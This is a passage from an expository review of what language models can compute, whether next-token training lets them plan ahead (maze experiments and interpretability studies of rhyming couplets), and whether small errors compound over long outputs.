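steps. With 1,000 symbols, that is almost a billion calls to the model, compared with about 2,000 for a move to the left. The construction proves that something is possible, but nobody would compute this way.

To get a universal computer, the construction starts with a known universal Turing machine that has 15 states and two symbols, and translates it into 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Each rule takes two symbols and returns one or two. The model writes two symbols only when the Turing machine reaches the end of the text and needs another blank cell. Without the rules that return two symbols, the text could never grow, and the system's memory would be limited to the length of the input.

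They then found a single system prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, applied all 2,027 rules correctly at a temperature of zero. Each step depends only on the prompt and the two symbols that the model reads, so checking 2,027 cases covers every possible run, including runs that never end. The prompt contained the whole list of rules, so at each step the model had to look up the right one.

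### The same result with an untrained network

Google had retired the Gemini model, so nobody else could check the result. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) therefore repeated the test in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, using a version of Llama 4, whose weights are public, and a smaller system with 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. An automated search revised the prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model had got wrong, until the model got every rule right.

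Lewandowski and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. These networks could not use an English prompt, so they trained two other networks, an encoder that turned each symbol into a list of numbers for the random network and a decoder that turned the output back into a symbol. They kept the random network fixed. They tested three architectures with 30 random starting points each, and every run succeeded when the lists had 64 numbers. They conclude that training does not create a language model's computational power but improves its "programmability", meaning how easily someone can find an input that produces a desired behaviour.

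The random network had to combine the symbols, because the encoder handles one symbol at a time and can't apply a rule that depends on two. Training still had a lot of freedom in setting the translation, since with about 250 symbols and 64 numbers for each, it could in effect adjust 16,000 numbers to satisfy 1,857 rules. The experiment therefore shows that a random network mixes its inputs richly enough that a purpose-built code can make it follow the rules. It also makes Turing-completeness much less impressive, because if a random network has the same computational power as Llama 4, that power can't explain anything Llama 4 does better.

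### What stays fixed and what grows

The claims that a language model is a finite-state machine and that it is a universal computer contradict each other unless they define "language model" differently. Cui and colleagues trace much of the confusion to proofs that use a different model for each input length. By definition, a Turing-complete system is a single system that can handle inputs of any length. A series of models with ever-larger windows doesn't meet this condition, because each model handles inputs only up to a fixed length. Such proofs still show how large a context window and how much numerical precision a task requires.

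Their own analysis keeps the model fixed and varies the context manager, the software that decides which text the model sees at each step. Some coding assistants, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, can replace the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary. A system that relies on this alone reads its input once and never retains more text than fits in the context window, so it is at most as powerful as a finite-state machine. If the software instead adds each new token to the end of a text that the model reads through repeatedly, the system matches a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of the input. Allowing two tokens per step, or memory that the model can read and write, can make the system Turing-complete.

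Schuurmans and colleagues describe their model as unaided, and it does apply the rules without help from another program. But the software stores a text of unlimited length and keeps feeding it back to the model. That text serves as the Turing machine's tape, and without it the finite-state theorem applies again.

A model with an unlimited context window would still be limited in what it can compute. Qiao and colleagues prove that a fixed transformer whose internal numbers have a fixed precision can't do arithmetic of unlimited length, even if it can read an input of any length and write out its working. For example, each one added to the sum 1+1+1 changes the answer. But as the sum gets longer, the numbers that encode each token's position eventually start to repeat, and each token's share of the network's attention can become so small that it rounds to zero. At some length, the network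 can no longer tell all the sums apart.

Even with perfect precision, each token's influence fades in a long text. Qiao and colleagues prove that in a transformer with $L$ layers, changing one token before the last changes the network's output by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the length of the text and $C$ depends on the network. With two layers, this bound falls by a factor of 500 as the text grows from 1,000 to a million tokens. For many tasks, such a model must eventually fail if it has to favour each correct token by a fixed margin. Whether a transformer with perfect precision could be Turing-complete without such a condition remains open.

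They get the opposite result for agents. Their agent combines fixed-precision transformers with a memory and simple tools that read and update it, and each turn of the loop carries out one step of a Turing machine. The transformers' limited precision no longer matters because they handle only a small piece of work at a time.

| System | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| One model that loses all text outside its window | What a finite-state machine can (Viriyasuthee) |
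| One model with an unlimited window but fixed precision | Less than a Turing machine, and not arithmetic of every length (Qiao and colleagues) |
| A larger model for each longer input | Any polynomial-time problem, given enough written steps (Merrill and Sabharwal) |
| One model with summaries of earlier text | At most what a finite-state machine can (Cui and colleagues) |
| One model with a text that comes round again but cannot grow | What a Turing machine can with memory proportional to the input (Cui and colleagues) |
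| One model with memory that can grow without limit and suitable access to it | What any Turing machine can (Schuurmans and colleagues; Qiao and colleagues) |

What a model can compute depends on how it can access its memory, as well as how much it has. Viriyasuthee analyses agents that break a task into subtasks, finish each one and return to the task above it, such as ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and using tools. On this account, these agents have the power of a pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine with a stack on which it can only add or remove the top item. Such a machine can match brackets of any depth, but it can't check that a text contains equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order. Agents that can also look up any of their own earlier results, using labels that can grow without limit, are Turing-complete. Cui and colleagues point out that calling a Turing-complete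 tool makes the whole system Turing-complete whatever the model, so a real agent that can run Python programs can already compute more than a pushdown automaton.

### What memory changes in tasks of ordinary size

Better access to memory can also help when the task is small. Suppose a project has 30 parts, each of which depends on the results of all the earlier ones. In Viriyasuthee's analysis, an agent that can't look up earlier results has to work them out again each time, which takes at least $2^{29}$ operations, or about 537 million. With lookup, the number of operations for $n$ parts grows roughly as $n^2 \log_2 n$, which is about 4,400 for 30 parts if the constant factor is ignored. The agent without lookup could finish in principle, but it might need too many operations to be practical.

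Qiao and colleagues also tested models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions of up to 30 operations, both in a single call and as agents. In the single call, the model could write out its reasoning. As an agent, the model repeatedly chose the next operation and worked it out, and a simple tool put each result back into the expression. On the longest expressions, the agent's accuracy was 18 to 35 percentage points higher, depending on the model. On short ones, the agent sometimes did no better or did worse, because each extra call was another chance to make a mistake. Over the whole set, the agent raised the accuracy of GLM-4.5-Air from 73% to 83%. The model's mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but answers that were cut off or in the wrong format rose from 11 to 90.

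This is useful evidence that storing intermediate steps in external memory helps, but it doesn't test the theorem about unlimited inputs, because an expression with 30 operations takes up a tiny part of a modern context window. The models also made mistakes on expressions that a pocket calculator, which is also a finite-state machine, would evaluate correctly.

### Computational class, goals and novelty

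Pursuing a goal can take very little memory. The walker that tracked a moving goal in a five-cell corridor had only 25 states. The bridging premise that finite-state machines can't pursue goals is therefore no better than the same premise about Markov chains.

A bounded window is a practical problem for long projects because an agent that works for weeks writes far more than its window can hold. Whether it is still pursuing its original goal at the end depends partly on what the software keeps. Most goals take only a few sentences to state, so a summary can preserve them indefinitely. But if the summary leaves out a condition such as "don't contact the customer", the model won't see that condition again unless it can reread its instructions from a file. Turing completeness isn't required for any of this, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep its goal, since the agent may never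 open the file.

Turing-completeness guarantees that a system can produce novel results in principle, but this has almost no practical value. A short program can list every possible text in order of length and use a proof checker to keep only the valid proofs. Given unlimited time and memory, it will print every theorem that the checker's rules allow, including those nobody has thought of. But nearly all possible texts are gibberish, and there are so many of them that the program would print nothing of interest in anyone's lifetime. Useful novelty depends on finding something good without trying nearly everything, and a system's computational class doesn't determine whether it can do that.

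Lewandowski and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from universality. Because some prompt exists for any computable behaviour, they argue that language models' reported failures at planning, logical reasoning and correcting their own mistakes shouldn't be attributed to inherent computational limits, and are in principle failures to find the right prompt. This argument applies to a model inside their modified loop, but most people use models in the ordinary one. Even in the modified loop, the prompt may have to contain a complete program for the task. In that case, someone who wanted the model to prove a new theorem would first have to supply a program that can find the proof.

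The positive theorems have a similar gap. When Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can solve a problem, they show that suitable weights exist, usually by constructing them. Training has to find such weights from examples, and may instead find a shortcut that works only on inputs like the training examples. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that Turing-completeness doesn't determine whether a model can learn a solution, generalise it or use it reliably.

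## Can a model that writes one token at a time plan ahead?

Writing one token at a time, without being able to change earlier tokens, places few limits on a language model's ability to plan ahead, as people often do when they know how a sentence will end before they start it. Whether training teaches a model to plan is a harder question, and the evidence is mixed.

### The chain rule and its price

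Suppose a writer always chooses an animal first and then the article to go before it. She writes "a cat" 70% of the time, "an owl" 20% and "an eagle" 10%. A model that writes from left to right can produce the same phrases in the same proportions. It writes "a" with probability 0.7 and "an" with probability 0.3, and after "an" it writes "owl" two times out of three. Nobody who saw only the finished phrases could tell whether the writer or the model had written them.

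By the chain rule, the same is possible for texts of any kind. The correct probability of the next token is

$$p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})=\frac{\text{total probability of all texts that begin with }x_1\dots x_t}{\text{total probability of all texts that begin with }x_1\dots x_{t-1}}.$$

The totals cover every way the text could continue, so exactly right next-token probabilities account for the whole future at every step, just as the 0.3 for "an" includes both owls and eagles. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan call this arguably the most tempting defence of next-token models. It refutes any argument that a model can't plan simply because it outputs one token at a time.

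However, the right probabilities may be very hard to compute. Take the sentence "The prime factors of 8633 are 89 and 97". Someone who picks 89 and 97 first only has to multiply them, but someone who writes from left to right has to factor 8633. Nobody knows a fast way to factor numbers with hundreds of digits. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala show that if factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, any ordinary language model fails to complete such sentences once the numbers are large enough. A model that can make notes before it answers could choose the primes there, but that doesn't help when a user supplies the number.

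Bachmann and Nagarajan ask whether training teaches a model the correct probabilities. They set aside the separate worry that small errors compound over a long text, because that worry assumes the model has learned nearly correct probabilities and makes mistakes only when using them to generate text.

### A maze that next-token training fails to solve

Their test is a simple maze, which they call a path-star graph. Several corridors lead away from a start, none branches, and one ends at the goal. The model receives a shuffled list of links, the start and the goal, and has to write the route. For example, the links might be 12→40, 7→55, 21→68, 7→12, 55→21 and 40→3, with the start at 7 and the goal at 68. The answer is 7, 55, 21, 68. Only the step from 7 is hard, because 7 leads to both 12 and 55. Working backward from the goal makes this step easy, since only 21 leads to 68, only 55 leads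 to 21 and only 7 leads to 55.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 mazes of each shape and tested them on new mazes of the same shape. GPT-Mini, a small transformer, and Mamba, a recurrent model, started from scratch. GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, had already been trained on ordinary text. The models found the route about 49% of the time with two corridors, 19 to 20% with five, and 8 to 10% with ten. These rates are no better than choosing a corridor at random, even though the models reproduced the routes in their training mazes perfectly.

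The cause is teacher forcing. When the model learns to predict 21 in the example, it sees the correct earlier nodes, 7 and 55, so it only has to find the link that starts with 55 and doesn't need to know the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The model soon predicts every step after the first correctly, and then it learns nothing more from those steps.

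The first step is now very hard to learn. To get it right on new mazes, the model has to trace the route back from the goal through several lookups, and one wrong lookup makes the answer useless. Ten candidate operations for each of five lookups would give 100,000 combinations. Nearly all are equally bad, so training provides no signal about which ones are close. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that a network with a bias towards repeating the same operation would have to try only ten combinations.

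Several of their experiments support this account. When they forced a model into a random corridor, it almost always followed that corridor to the end, whether or not the goal was there. When they supplied the correct first step, GPT-Mini made very few mistakes, even on routes of 40 nodes. They also trained GPT-2 Large on the first step alone. With five corridors, it was right 18.9% of the time, about what guessing would give, so the first step is hard to learn in isolation. The later steps might have taught the model how to trace the route, but the shortcut lets it predict them without learning to do so.

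Per-token accuracy hides the problem. In a maze with four nodes after the start, a model that sees the correct earlier nodes predicts three of the four perfectly and guesses the other. If there are five corridors, the guess is right one time in five, so the model gets 80% of the tokens right but only 20% of the routes.

Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that no added procedure for checking and backtracking can recover a plan from such a model, because the model hasn't learned one. A program could still solve this maze by rerunning the model until a route reached the goal, which would take about five attempts on average. In a task with ten such choices in a row and no feedback until the end, the same method would take almost ten million attempts.

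### Changing what the model sees in training

The same models can learn the task if the training changes. The figures below are the percentages of correct routes with five corridors.

| Training | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Route written from goal to start | 100 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Teacherless | 0 | 99.0 | 0 |

Writing the route backwards makes every step a simple lookup. Training on reversed routes is still next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so the objective alone doesn't cause the failure. The failure also requires a writing order that puts the hardest decision first. Addition written in the usual order does this too, because the first digit of a sum can depend on a carry from the last. A small transformer learned to add three-digit numbers from fewer examples when it wrote the answer backwards.

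Teacherless training replaces the correct earlier tokens with identical dummy tokens, so the model has to predict the whole route from the maze alone and can't use the shortcut. GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes first, which suggests that it learned, without being shown, that the route is easiest to trace from the goal. But training a model this way is difficult. The two models without pretraining failed completely with five corridors, and GPT-2 Large failed on the longest routes and with twenty corridors.

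Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, changed only the training data. They inserted a piece of what comes later into an earlier part of a text, between two special markers, and fine-tuned pretrained models on a mixture of original and altered texts. In the maze, they inserted part of the route beyond the first step. Accuracy rose from 20% to 100% with five corridors and from 5% to 100% with twenty, even when the models wrote the route in the ordinary way, without writing an intermediate goal first. On mazes with two corridors and a longer route, accuracy stayed at about 50% with ordinary writing and rose to 91% only when the model first wrote an intermediate goal of its own and then a route through it.

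That last result suggests that a model could plan in practice by writing an outline before an essay, or by tracing a maze backwards in its notes. Bachmann and Nagarajan agree that training on written-out reasoning is an immediate remedy, but they are less sure how to supply such reasoning for stories. In their example, Bob attacks his friend Alex and later turns out to be a double agent who meant to lose. The story's author must have planned the revelation before writing the attack. They conjecture that a model trained on finished stories would learn to explain whatever had already happened and would invent the earlier events more or less at random. They have not tested this conjecture or any model larger than GPT-2 Large, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

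The maze result shows that a model trained to predict the next token doesn't always learn what its architecture could express. It doesn't support the bridging premise that such a model can never learn to look ahead, because models given the same kind of training succeeded when the route was reversed or the data was altered.

### A theorem in favour of next-token training

Cao and Vempala (2025) prove a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They define a distinguisher as a test that examines a text up to some position, along with the next $k$ tokens, and either flags that continuation or doesn't. It might flag a couplet that doesn't rhyme or a proof with an invalid step. The test's advantage is how much more often it flags the model's continuations than the real ones, averaged over all positions in the text. If a test flags 30% of the model's couplets and 10% of the real ones,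 its advantage is 0.2.

The theorem concerns recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a fixed number of values forward as memory. Choose a window $k$, a largest acceptable advantage $\varepsilon$ and a maximum size and running time for the tests. Then, with a probability of at least 90%, a simple procedure that minimises next-token loss at two network sizes yields a model against which no such test has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. The size of this model grows in proportion to

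$$\frac{k^2(\ell+k)}{\varepsilon^4},$$

where $\ell$ is the maximum size of the tests. It doesn't depend on how long the documents are.

The proof shows how to use any successful test to improve the model. If a test has advantage $\alpha$, making the continuations it flags less likely and rescaling the rest lowers the average loss per token by at least $\alpha^2/4k$. So if a slightly larger network can't reduce the loss by $\varepsilon^2/4k$, no test of the permitted size has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. With a window of $k=50$ tokens and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this threshold is 0.00005. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, guessing at random gives a loss of about 10.8, so the loss can fall by 0.00005 at most about 216,000 times. The procedure, which doesn't require knowing what the tests are, picks a starting size at random from ten times as many candidates, so for at least nine in ten of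 them, a slightly larger network would reduce the loss by less than 0.00005.

This matters for planning because a small test can check whether a text rhymes or a proof is valid, even when passing the test requires foresight. If the training texts rhyme, the model must rhyme almost as often, even if that requires preparation.

The guarantee holds only if training finds the network with the lowest possible loss for its size, where the loss is averaged over all texts of the relevant kind, including texts the model never saw. The theorem covers recurrent networks, not transformers. The network may also need an enormous amount of time, because the construction in the proof runs through every possible continuation of $k$ tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of ten tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ continuations. Cao and Vempala think such long running times are unavoidable for some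 kinds of text, such as the sentences about prime factors.

These conditions explain why the theorem is compatible with the maze result. A very small test can check that a route follows the links and ends at the goal. With five corridors, it would flag about 80% of the failed models' routes and none of the correct ones. By the reasoning in the proof, those models can't have had the lowest possible loss on new mazes. They didn't, because a model that can't tell which of five corridors is right has a loss of at least 1.61 on the first step, while one that traces the route back has a loss of zero. The theorem describes the best network, which training can fail to find, as it did in the maze. The models had fitted their training mazes perfectly, so the training loss could not push them any further toward a general solution.

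The averaging over positions also weakens the guarantee for planning. Suppose a 10,000-token document contains one crucial decision. A test with a 50-token window can detect a bad decision only from the 50 positions just before it, so even a model that always decides wrongly adds at most 50/10,000, or 0.005, to the advantage. A model could therefore be almost indistinguishable from its training texts on average and still get the most important choice in every document wrong.

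### Looking for a plan inside the network

Neither result shows what large models trained on ordinary text have learned. Researchers have tried to find out by examining a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute at each token. In the best-known study, from 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended with "like a starving rabbit" (described in Nainani, Watts and colleagues, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, 2025).

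Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researchers find these patterns by training an extra network to re-express the activations as a small number of such concepts.

Finding the word "rabbit" in the activations doesn't establish that the model was planning to write it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A researcher could predict its later tokens from its activations, but the task needs no plan. Researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out whether the model uses the information. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit"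 instead. The words before the rhyme also changed, and the comparison with a starving animal disappeared. They could also inject a word such as "green", which neither rhymed nor fitted, and the model wrote it.

Later researchers distinguish forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, something in the activations at an early position causes a particular later word or rhyme. In backward planning, it also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to that word or rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and this may cause it to write "Austin" later. But the model would have written "is" anyway, so this isn't backward planning.

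Lindsey and colleagues had only a few examples from one model, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. Four later studies therefore looked for planning in open models.

### Four studies of couplets in open models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters and found planning in nearly all of them. For each of ten rhymes, they recorded the activations at the end of many first lines. They then used a technique called steering: they subtracted the average for one rhyme, say "sick", from the average for another, say "pain", and added the difference to the activations at a single token as the model ran. With nearly all the models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed at all. In one case, steering changed "Soaring above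 where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. All the models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that such planning is universal and starts in models with only a billion parameters.

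Nainani and colleagues had reached a different result with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". To count the line as planned, they required that suppressing a feature for a specific later word change the next token and at least one token between it and the later word, and remove the later word from the text. No feature met all the conditions. Features for "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote the word, so the researchers classified the line as improvisation.

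On programming tasks, the same small model sometimes planned by their criteria. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each, which the program calls item 1. When the model was about to write the comma before the sorting rule, a feature promoting the "1" was already active, several tokens before the "1" would appear. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

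Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models from Alibaba, with up to 14 billion parameters. They found features for the sound of a rhyme at the end of the first line and changed them to those of a different rhyme. The larger models showed forward planning by ending the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with an ordinary rhyming rate of about 60%. To test for backward planning, in which a model chooses earlier words to prepare for the rhyme, they took the second lines written before and after the change and removed the last word from each. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme and had it finish both lines. It reached the new rhyme equally often from both, so the earlier words in the new line made that rhyme no more likely than those in the old line.

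Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, the line break held clearly more information about the rhyme than the next token did. They then copied activations from a run with a different first line into the original run, a method called patching. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect at any layer, although the probes could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 78%.

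| Study | What the researchers changed | Evidence of planning in couplets |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Average activations for a rhyme, at the last word or the line break | Forward and backward in all 23 models, though weaker in small ones |
| Nainani and colleagues | Features for one specific later word | None in Gemma-2-2B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Features for the sound of the rhyme, at the end of the first line | Forward in the larger Qwen-3 models, little backward |
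| Ma and Rui | All activations at one layer, at the last word or the line break | The line break affects the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B |

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models they tested, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. This agrees well with the results of Ma and Rui, who didn't test Gemma2.

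Changing the activations at the last word of the first line can alter the rhyme in the second, but this is weak evidence of a plan. A model that rhymes "night" with "fright" has to use information from "fright" at some point, and it could do so only at the end of the second line. The line break has no sound of its own, so an effect there means that the model has copied the information forward before starting the second line. Ma and Rui traced this copying to five attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. But they measured the rhyme at the end of the line, so their result doesn't show whether the words in between prepare for it.

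The tests for backward planning differ too. In the fill-in test of Maar and colleagues, the model is given only the second line, so even a slight preparation for the rhyme can raise the score, but a shared topic can raise it too. If the first line is about a bird's wing, the second may well be about singing, which makes "sing" a likely last word even if the model never planned a rhyme. Steering could also raise the score through shared meaning, because lines that end in "night", "light" and "bright" resemble each other in meaning as well as sound.

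Hanna and Ameisen avoid some of this by comparing two lines under the same steering. However, steering may push the model so hard towards the new rhyme that the words before it make little difference, which would hide weak planning. When they stopped steering, the model returned to the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time from the old line and about 60% of the time from the new one. That looks like some preparation for the new rhyme, but they had used only couplets that rhymed before steering, which inflates the figure for the old line.

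Nainani and colleagues used yet another standard and looked for a plan to write one specific word. A model that prepares for any word ending in "-abit" would fail their test but could pass the others. The phrase "implicit planning" therefore covers several distinct abilities, and the studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest.

### Planning one word ahead

The evidence is more consistent for a much simpler task. Hanna and Ameisen gave their models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant", so the model has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a", the mid-sized ones sometimes chose "an", and the 14-billion-parameter model usually did. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and multiplying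 their activations by five made the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models choose it much more often.

Hanna and Ameisen use another task to address the possible objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. Five dogs are present and four leave, so the text should continue "there is 1". The verb and the number don't form a fixed phrase. Some smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog", which suggests that they had the answer but didn't use it in time to choose the right verb.

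Maar and colleagues found a similar effect with questions. When they steered a model from the answer "eye" towards the answer "heart", it also used "an" less and "a" more. This held across their 23 models, including versions with no post-training. Those versions were trained only to predict the next token, yet a representation of a later word changed an earlier one. The bridging premise that a system trained this way cannot learn to look ahead is therefore false as a general claim, although the distance in this case is only a word or two.

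Training plausibly also teaches this, because predicting "an" correctly lowers the loss and often requires predicting the next noun. Longer plans are harder to learn, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns them only after it has run out of simpler ways to lower its loss. A large model may therefore learn to plan for articles but not for couplets. Hanna and Ameisen add that teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to plan, because a model that fails to predict "an" in training is given the correct article anyway and never has to continue the sentence from its mistake.

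Reinforcement learning on a model's own output removes this protection, because the model has to continue from whatever it wrote and its reward depends on the result. Hanna and Ameisen expect such training to increase the pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues found that post-trained models scored higher than base models on their planning measures, which fits this idea. However, post-training also made the models better at rhyming, and it usually involves more than reinforcement learning.

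## Do small errors add up until long tasks fail?

A model that plans well can still fail at a long task if it makes small mistakes and builds on them. The best-known argument that this must happen comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture he gave at Harvard. He pictures all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text out of the smaller tree, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

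$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n.$$

With $e=0.001$, this gives a 37% chance at 1,000 tokens and 0.0045% at 10,000, halving about every 700 tokens. LeCun concludes that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. The argument is about reliability, but it also matters for goals, because an agent whose errors accumulate can't pursue one for long.

### What the formula assumes

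LeCun (2025) presented the formula again in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* and added that it assumes independent errors. He had already called this "a very strong assumption" in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The formula can be far off when errors are not independent. Suppose a model never goes wrong on half of all questions and has an error rate of 0.01 per token on the other half. Its average error rate is 0.005, so the formula gives a 0.7% chance of a correct answer at 1,000 tokens. The true figure is 50%, because all the errors occur in the harder half of the questions.

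The formula also assumes that every token has the same chance of being wrong, although a model is much less likely to get the last word of "once upon a time" wrong than the result of a long multiplication. It allows for many acceptable answers, since LeCun's inner tree can contain more than one. But if only one wording is acceptable, even a harmless synonym counts as an error, and $e$ is much higher.

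The assumption that a text can't recover from an error is less clear, because what counts as an error depends on which answers the user accepts. Suppose a model writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and corrects this to 56 two lines later. If the user accepts answers that contain corrections, the text never left the tree of correct answers, so "54" wasn't an error in the relevant sense. If the user accepts only flawless text, the model failed at "54" and no later correction could help.

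Once $e$ counts only irreparable errors, a version of the formula holds without independence. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ ruins a text that could still have become a correct answer. By the chain rule,

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n).$$

This product shrinks exponentially if $e_t$ stays above some fixed positive value. If $e_t$ falls fast enough as the text goes on, the product levels off above zero. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether the risk of an irreparable error persists throughout a long text.

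Fridman suggested in the interview that training might pull a text back towards the truth, which Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, calls a completely reasonable rebuttal. LeCun replied that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the rest are too varied to cover. His reply mainly concerns unusual prompts, and it applies to long answers only if a mistake makes the text itself unusual. For example, a model that wrongly writes that a chess player has lost her queen must continue from a position that doesn't match the game. A commenter in the forum discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* objects that unfamiliar text needn't lead to nonsense, because a model that has learned general patterns may still produce sensible next steps in a situation it has never seen.

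### What repair changes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a simple alternative in which a text is either on track or in error and can move between the two. Suppose a text on track goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each token, and a text in error gets back on track with probability 0.05. An error then lasts 20 tokens on average. In the long run, the text is in error for a share of

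$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.05}\approx 0.02,$$

or 2% of the time. After 10,000 tokens, it is on track with a probability of 98%, while the probability that it never went wrong is still 0.0045%.

Which of these figures matters depends on the task. If someone only needs the result of a calculation, ten corrected slips in the working don't matter. But if an agent emails the wrong customer, noticing the mistake 20 tokens later doesn't undo the email.

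The repair rate of 0.05 is invented, and the example assumes that the model can repair every error. If one error in a hundred is irreparable, about 90% of texts reach 10,000 tokens without one, but only 37% reach 100,000. The share of texts without an irreparable error still falls exponentially with length, but a hundred times more slowly than if no errors could be repaired.

LeCun's preferred design also needs a way to correct errors. It would plan by using the same world model to predict the result of each action in turn, so one wrong prediction could make all the later ones wrong. It can limit these errors by observing what happens and planning again, but an agent built on a language model can do that too.

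### Do only a few tokens matter?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, point out that language models often correct themselves partway through an answer, and credit the writer Gwern with the observation that this conflicts with steadily growing error. Their own proposal divides tokens into two groups. A few key tokens depend on distant context or general knowledge, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and have a high error rate. The rest follow from grammar and the surrounding text, and their error rate approaches zero as context accumulates. With $k$ key tokens,

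$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

They cite a study by Fang and colleagues, which found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. This finding doesn't by itself support the proposal, which works only if the number of these key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If their share stays the same, their number grows in proportion to the text and the decline is still exponential.

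For example, suppose a 1,000-token text has 100 key tokens with an error rate of 0.01, and the other tokens are never wrong. The text is correct 37% of the time. What happens at 10,000 tokens depends on how the number of key tokens grows:

| Growth in key tokens | Key tokens at 10,000 | Chance of a correct text |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| With the square root of length | 316 | 4% |
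| With the logarithm of length | 133 | 26% |
| None | 100 | 37% |

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that the number of key tokens grows slowly with length, because they think even a book-length argument involves a bounded number of critical decisions. That is plausible for some texts, but a computer program ten times as long probably contains many more decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and both error rates on a single benchmark, and they call their framework "a synthesis, not a derivation".

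Some of their evidence is also compatible with the formula they reject. They cite a large gain on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from having a model answer each question several times and taking the most common answer. They say uniformly compounding errors would rule out such a gain. But if 37% of the answers are right and the wrong ones all differ, the most common answer will usually be right.

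In a follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors*, some of the same researchers study how many kinds of error there are (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026). They prove that if new kinds keep appearing, no finite set of fixes can guarantee a low error rate for every kind. They also prove that within a narrow use, such as reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction, the number of fixes needed per hard decision grows very slowly with the length of the text and eventually stops growing. This second result assumes, among other things, that a single text exposes a model to new kinds of failure only slowly and that a few kinds account for most failures.

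As evidence that errors repeat, Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that two error types, AssertionError and NameError, account for 86% of failures on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. But in Python, an AssertionError usually means that the program gave the wrong result in a test. Dozens of unrelated mistakes can produce it, and no single fix would remove them all. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that such counts depend on how finely researchers divide the categories, and that reliability remains hard to achieve where the number of hard decisions grows with the task. Their results may help a company that uses a model for one kind of work, but they don't remove the worry about long tasks.

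### A proof that assumes mistakes last

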